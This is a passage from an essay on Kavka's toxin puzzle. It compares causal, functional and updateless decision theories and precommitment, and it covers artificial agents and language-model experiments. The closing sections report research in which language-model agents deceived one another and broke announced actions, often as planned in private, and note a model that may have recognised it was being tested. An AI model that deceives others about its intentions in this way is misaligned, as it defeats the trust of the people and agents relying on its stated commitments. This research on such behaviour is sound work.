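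Yudkowsky's longer paper supports this reading. He describes an agent, Gloria, who always makes the decision with the best result in problems where only the decision matters, and he says a TDT agent that fully understands the problem will choose as she does. But he postpones the complete algorithm, so this conclusion relies on his description of what TDT achieves rather than on a worked calculation for the case where the agent can see the money.

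For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares provide such a calculation, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Their agent sees the million and still takes one box. The agent considers changing only the output it gives on seeing a full box, but its calculation still includes the possibility that the box is empty. The same method applies to the toxin. With a scanner that is right 99 times in 100, the agent can expect $980,100 if it drinks when it sees the money and not otherwise, and $10,000 if it leaves the toxin, so FDT recommends drinking.

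It seems odd to reason about an empty account while looking at a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every decision theory requires agents to imagine things that cannot happen. In a deterministic world only one act is possible, but a CDT agent still has to imagine the others. This answers the charge that FDT agents are uniquely deluded, but it doesn't show which impossible situations FDT agents should imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out what else would differ if a computation had a different output. This is a bigger problem in the toxin puzzle than in the hitchhiker case, because Kavka doesn't specify how his scanner works.

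The driver also has a motive to find out what you will actually do, because she wants her money, whereas the billionaire does not care whether you drink. Refusing to pay the driver means cheating someone who saved your life, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is one reason people who would pay her might still take both transparent boxes. Drinking the toxin repays nobody, so the intuition that you should pay the driver gives little support for drinking.

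### Spohn's early decision

Spohn defends drinking without giving up CDT. He represents the puzzle as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In the usual graph, the scan leads to the reward and drinking leads to illness, with no arrow between the two, so you do best to leave the toxin. Spohn objects that this omits the decision, which is itself an event with causes and effects. Where it belongs depends on when you make it:

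```
Late decision (afternoon)

    scan -------> reward
    decision ---> drink ---> illness

Early decision (before midnight)

             +--> scan ----> reward
    decision |
             +--> drink ---> illness
```

You should still not drink the toxin if you decide after the scan. But if you decide before it, your decision causes both the scan's reading and your drinking, so you should decide to drink because the prize outweighs the illness. No cause comes after its effect here. If you remove the decision from the graph of this second case, you need an arrow from drinking back to the scan to keep them linked, but that arrow only reflects their common cause. Spohn compares this to someone whose desire to smoke directly causes lung cancer, although smoking itself is harmless. That person has good reason not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

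For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Otherwise the decision might not lead to drinking, and the reading of the agent's intention would no longer reliably indicate whether the agent will drink. Whether people can decide this firmly is a separate question about precommitment.

TDT graphs have the same shape as Spohn's, with arrows from a decision to both the prediction and the act, and both theories compare options by varying the decision. But Spohn's decision is a mental event that happens before midnight and physically causes the reading, while Yudkowsky's is the result of a computation, which has no date. TDT can therefore recommend taking one box even if you first hear of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has finished. For that case, Spohn has to suppose you were committed to one box all along, perhaps without having thought about it, and he acknowledges that this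 may be a weak point. He does not need that assumption for the toxin, because the offer requires a decision before midnight. A causal decision theorist has to accept less to adopt Spohn's argument than to adopt TDT, but his argument gives no reason to drink to someone who reaches the afternoon still undecided.

### How UDT differs from Gauthier's and McClennen's views

UDT evaluates policies, which you can have without ever adopting them. Gauthier evaluates ways of deliberating and asks which commitments they should lead you to keep, while McClennen evaluates plans you have adopted. Suppose the billionaire scans you in your sleep. The next afternoon you find a million dollars in your account, a vial on the table and a note explaining that he paid you because the scan showed you would drink in this situation. You have made no commitment and adopted no plan, so Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts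 have nothing to apply to, but UDT still recommends drinking. Yudkowsky considers this sort of generality an advantage. He agrees with McClennen that being resolute is better than paying to bind yourself, but thinks not needing resoluteness is better still. This generality also makes UDT harder to accept, since you would be making yourself ill over an offer you hadn't heard of until after you were paid.

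The theories also judge from different standpoints. UDT judges from your standpoint before you observe anything. Gauthier applies his test when the time comes to act, and McClennen wants a plan to be defensible both at the outset and when you act.

UDT and Gauthier's test for single commitments disagree about whether to carry out a threat that has failed. Suppose a threat works 95% of the time and gains you $100 when it does, but carrying it out after it fails costs you $1,000. The expected value of this policy is 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $1,000 = $45. If others respond to whether you would carry out the threat, UDT recommends making it and carrying it out if it fails. Under Gauthier's test, you should not carry out the failed threat, because you would be worse off than if you had never made it. McClennen's position is less clear, because the best plan requires carrying out the threat but is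 hard to defend once the threat has failed.

FDT has a similar consequence for blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000, threatens to cause $1,000,000 of damage otherwise, and targets only people she predicts will pay. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09 per cent of people who would refuse, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $900, which is less than paying. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving her letter, and loses $1,000,000. If her error rate were above 0.1 per cent, it would pay.

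A fallible scanner creates the same disagreement about whether to drink the toxin. Suppose the billionaire requires you to intend to drink whether or not he pays, and the scanner wrongly reports that you lack this intention. Under Gauthier's test, you may refuse the toxin, since drinking it would leave you worse off than if you had never formed the intention. But you can foresee this at midnight, so you cannot form the unconditional intention. A UDT agent can form it, and drinks the toxin even if the scanner's mistake leaves it unpaid.

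## Precommitment in people and in artificial agents

A UDT agent needs no preparation to win the billionaire's money. Anyone else would have to bind themselves before midnight, and could try to do so in three ways: by arranging an outside penalty for not drinking, by changing themselves into someone who will drink, or by deciding to drink and relying on that decision to hold.

### What Kavka's rules exclude

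The billionaire's contract forbids using penalties or certain ways of changing yourself, such as hypnosis, to form the intention. It could hardly forbid every change, because the intention the billionaire is paying for is itself a change in you. Trying to form the intention just by deciding to breaks no rule, but Kavka thinks it won't work.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding yourself to a course of action so that going back on it would be impossible or leave you much worse off. By that definition, a decision by itself is a commitment only if you can't reverse it or would suffer for doing so. Suppose breaking a resolution would shame you as much as losing $15,000. Not drinking the toxin would then be worse for you than the illness, so you should drink even under CDT. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, favours this kind of design. To make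 an agent resist blackmail, an engineer can give it pride or a vengeful streak and let it follow CDT. But Kavka stipulates that you take no pride in keeping promises to yourself. You would have to acquire that pride by midnight, and his story doesn't settle whether the contract allows that.

A computer program could change itself more directly. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a CDT agent would choose to overwrite its own source code so that it wouldn't follow CDT in a case like Newcomb's problem. It would have the same motive on the evening of the billionaire's offer, because an edit made before midnight can affect the scan.

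Whether this is a forbidden trick depends on what the program writes. It might add an instruction that makes it drink the toxin at three o'clock, whatever it thinks by then. Like Gauthier's couch and timer, this leaves no choice to make in the afternoon and so, arguably, no intention in Kavka's sense. If the program replaces CDT with UDT, it will still weigh its reasons in the afternoon and conclude that it should drink. Something similar happens to a person who reads Gauthier that evening and finds him convincing, and the contract doesn't forbid changing your mind about what is rational. Kavka could object that the program adopted UDT for the money and not because UDT is correct. That would be a criticism of the program's rationality, but it wouldn't entitle the billionaire to withhold the million.

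### Is a past decision only a suggestion?

Sceptics about precommitment think that deciding early achieves nothing. You still have to choose in the afternoon, and you can ignore last night's resolution as freely as a close friend's recommendation. People who resolve to do the dishes tomorrow often don't. The toxin is a harder case because the resolution is defeated by a calculation that CDT endorses, not by weakness of will. The sceptics add that if people can't precommit, rationality can't require them to. This threatens Spohn's defence of drinking, which relies on an early decision that causes the later act.

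People often do things because they decided to earlier, whatever they feel at the time. A tired cyclist who set out to ride 100 miles may rest for a while and then ride on. People sometimes fail to carry out their earlier decisions, but they also sometimes fail to follow CDT, and that doesn't make following CDT impossible. A sceptic about precommitment can answer that the cyclist really decided at the rest stop, with the morning's plan as one consideration among several. Both descriptions fit what the cyclist did. In the toxin puzzle it may not matter which is right, as long as the previous night's decision counts for more in the afternoon than avoiding a day's illness.

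A bolder reply is that the thought experiment is inconsistent and so proves nothing. A sceptic who accepts a device that reliably detects at midnight what you will do tomorrow must accept that something has settled the matter by then, yet the argument against drinking seems to treat it as still open. But it may already be settled that you won't drink. There is no contradiction in a perfect scanner that fails everyone who takes the test, and Kavka's argument implies something close to that. His scanner also detects intentions, which people can abandon, so even a passing result need not settle whether you drink.

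### A program that stores its decision

For a machine, precommitment looks easy. It needs a memory and one conditional instruction:

```
choose(situation):
    if memory holds a decision for this situation:
        return the stored decision
    otherwise:
        return whatever CDT recommends
```

Suppose the memory is empty on the evening of the offer. The program uses CDT to work out whether to store "drink" as its decision for tomorrow afternoon. The scan has not happened yet, so the entry can still affect the result. With a perfect scanner, storing it is worth $990,000 and storing nothing is worth $0, so the program stores it. At midnight the scanner reads the code and the memory and finds that the program will drink. The money arrives by 10 a.m. In the afternoon the program looks up its situation, finds the entry and drinks, without using CDT to decide whether to drink.

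An early decision can therefore control a later act, at least in a machine. Kavka could accept this. On his view, the stored entry isn't an intention, because it is a command the program issued to itself and contains no reasons for drinking.

The program also runs into trouble when circumstances change. Suppose someone has swapped the toxin for a lethal poison. If the entry covers any vial on the table that afternoon, the program drinks the poison. If the entry lists every expected detail, a vial of the wrong colour makes the search fail, and the program falls back on CDT and doesn't drink. The program needs a rule for exceptions that is fixed in advance, because in the afternoon CDT would recommend making any exception that saved $10,000. Gauthier left the same problem unsolved when he allowed people to change their minds in significantly different circumstances.

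Suppose the program can delete entries. If it uses CDT in the afternoon to decide whether to keep this one, it will delete it, and a good scanner would have foreseen that at midnight. A second entry forbidding the deletion doesn't help if the program can delete that too. Locking the memory stops the regress, but then the program is bound by the lock rather than by its decision alone. The regress also stops if the program follows a theory that recommends keeping the entry, such as UDT, but a UDT agent would drink even without the entry.

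Agents built on language models may fail earlier, by never storing the decision. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that such agents cannot keep, and separately checks whether an agent wrote its promise to memory. An agent that wrote nothing down and starts each session afresh would have no decision to look up in the afternoon.

### Reading FDT as a theory of commitment

Most decision theorists agree that binding yourself in advance is sometimes worthwhile. For example, it would help to make yourself unable to pay before a blackmailer starts looking for people who are likely to pay. One proposal generalises this by having you commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Its supporters say that this leads to the same acts as FDT without any talk of changing the past. You only have to accept that the commitment was worth making, even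 if you don't call those acts rational.

Someone who made this commitment last year would drink the toxin while agreeing with Kavka that drinking it is irrational. According to step 5 of his argument, nobody could intend to do that. The proposal therefore needs a motive that persists despite this belief, and its supporters suggest loyalty to your past self. Whether people can acquire such loyalty, and how much suffering it could lead them to endure, are empirical questions.

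Bomb\*, a revised version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill, is an extreme test of it. You are the last person in the universe. A predictor, now long dead, has left you two transparent boxes, and you must take one. Taking the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if he predicted that you would take the right, and otherwise left it empty. He errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb in the left-hand box, and if you take that box, you will burn to death.

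FDT recommends the left-hand box. Under a policy of taking the right-hand box, you are certain to have to do the cleaning, while a policy of taking the left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death. If the cleaning is as bad as losing $100, the left-hand policy is better unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill regards this verdict as a decisive objection to FDT, since you can see the bomb and can avoid it by doing some cleaning. On the commitment reading, you can agree with him that taking the left-hand box is irrational. But you still take it and die, so this reading only makes FDT's advice easier to understand.

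Drinking the toxin is a much smaller sacrifice than keeping the commitment in Bomb\*, which will kill you. By the afternoon, the commitment to drink has also already earned you a million dollars, while the commitment in Bomb\* has earned you nothing. Gauthier's test for single commitments would therefore let you drink the toxin and still take the glitter in Bomb\*.

Schwarz raises the same objection with lower stakes. In his example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should still refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since not being blackmailed is no longer an option, though he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

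Another of his examples shows that the commitment reading and FDT are not equivalent. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might never have existed, and you value existing, so FDT recommends having them. A commitment you make now can't have influenced your father, so your existence gives you no reason to commit to having children. Likewise, if the billionaire had scanned you last week, committing tonight would be too late to win his money. Supporters think this difference hardly matters for people, because nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail.

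### Advising an agent and designing one

Part of the disagreement comes from using decision theory for two jobs, advising agents and designing them. An adviser considers your beliefs, your aims and the acts open to you at one moment, and recommends one of those acts. A designer chooses a decision procedure and evaluates how well it does on average over the whole problem.

If the scan tracks whether the agent will drink, the toxin puzzle uses the agent's decision procedure twice. At midnight the scanner predicts what the procedure would do on finding the money, and in the afternoon the agent follows the procedure. Someone advising the agent that afternoon would recommend not drinking the toxin, but a designer who expects an accurate scanner would prefer a procedure that drinks on seeing the money.

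You could accept both answers as answers to different questions, and MacAskill has suggested something similar. Defenders of the design view object that the adviser's question is about a situation that non-drinkers hardly ever reach. With a perfect scanner they would never get the money, so an agent who was sure of having it and sure of not drinking would be wrong about something. Kavka's terms weaken this objection because they let someone change his mind after the scan, and the adviser can tell such a person what to do next. A further objection is that an agent's decisions serve a common purpose, so good advice for the afternoon shouldn't conflict with the plan made the night before. McClennen would agree, but this assumes that past and future selves share a purpose, which someone unwilling to drink may deny.

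The best design for an agent depends on the world it will live in, and the description of a problem doesn't supply the initial probabilities that UDT needs. For example, you might have been just as likely to meet a billionaire who pays people for being unable to intend to drink. Schwarz makes a related point about FDT, that a sensible engineer would not build an FDT agent if someone were out to punish such agents.

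### Commitments that others can read

Something like the billionaire's scanner could exist for artificial agents, because other agents may be able to read their code. In game theory, a program equilibrium is a stable outcome among players who each submit a program that the others' programs can inspect. A program can then cooperate only if the other's code shows that it will cooperate too. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists ways this can fail, including when nobody can inspect the whole code and when an agent can modify it after the inspection. The toxin puzzle has the second problem, because the program may delete the stored entry after midnight.

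*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use". An agent could use the same kind of code to prove that it will return a favour or that it will carry out a threat. Kavka's nation could not sincerely intend to retaliate, but it could publish a program that would, and its enemy could check that the program contains no way to call off the retaliation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions the safeguard of allowing only commitments that are guaranteed not to leave any party worse off. It also cites experiments in which language-model agents playing games with open source code both cooperated with and deceived one another.

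Agents that can't prove what they will do can still rely on outside enforcement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets language-model agents write their own contracts, which would help when one agent must give something up before the other returns the benefit. The agents did poorly when their positions were unequal.

### Experiments on language models

No published experiment appears to have tested a language model on the toxin puzzle. The closest work tests models on related problems or checks whether they follow plans they have announced.

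DTBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, of which 407 have correct answers and 130 are about which choice a model favours. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40 per cent of the questions with correct answers right. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98 per cent of them right.

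Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5 finds that models which understand decision theory better tend to favour EDT over CDT. Mythos 5 also often reasoned about FDT. In 90 of 102 such transcripts, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always followed them. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Nobody had independently labelled what FDT recommends, and the model may have realised that it was being tested. None of the 102 transcripts covers a case where FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT, as it does in the toxin puzzle once you have seen the money.

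Training can change these preferences. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 chose whether to give up one point so that a copy of itself would gain two. The researchers rewarded each answer according to how its score compared with its group's average. Cooperating could never beat that average, so training favoured defection even though everyone would score more if all cooperated. Afterwards Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not undergo this training, each preferred FDT in 100 answers out of 100. Stating a preference for FDT is much easier than drinking the toxin once the money has arrived. A designer who wanted an agent to keep its commitments would also have to check that later training hadn't undone them.

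In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models act when their choices might be linked to another player's. They told each model how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was, from 0 to 100 per cent, and sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when similarity was 80 per cent, and it stopped cooperating at higher levels. In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff, as UDT would predict. However, some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so they were not reliably judging whether the link was real.

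*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the puzzle's gap between forming an intention at midnight and acting on it in the afternoon. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, and in each round they planned privately, announced an action and then acted. Over about 126,000 agent-rounds, the rate at which agents broke their announcements ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the private plan. A scanner that read the plans would have detected those breaches in advance, just as Kavka's scanner detects that someone intends to take the money and not drink.

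GPT-5.2 behaved differently in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. In 27.9 per cent of cases it planned and announced one action and then took another, and only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements were planned. The unplanned ones look like sincere intentions that the agent later abandoned, although Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what happens inside the model. The agents also saw the others' announcements before acting, so they could have changed course because they learned something new. In the toxin puzzle you learn nothing overnight that you hadn't expected, so a test of it would have to keep the agent's information the same.
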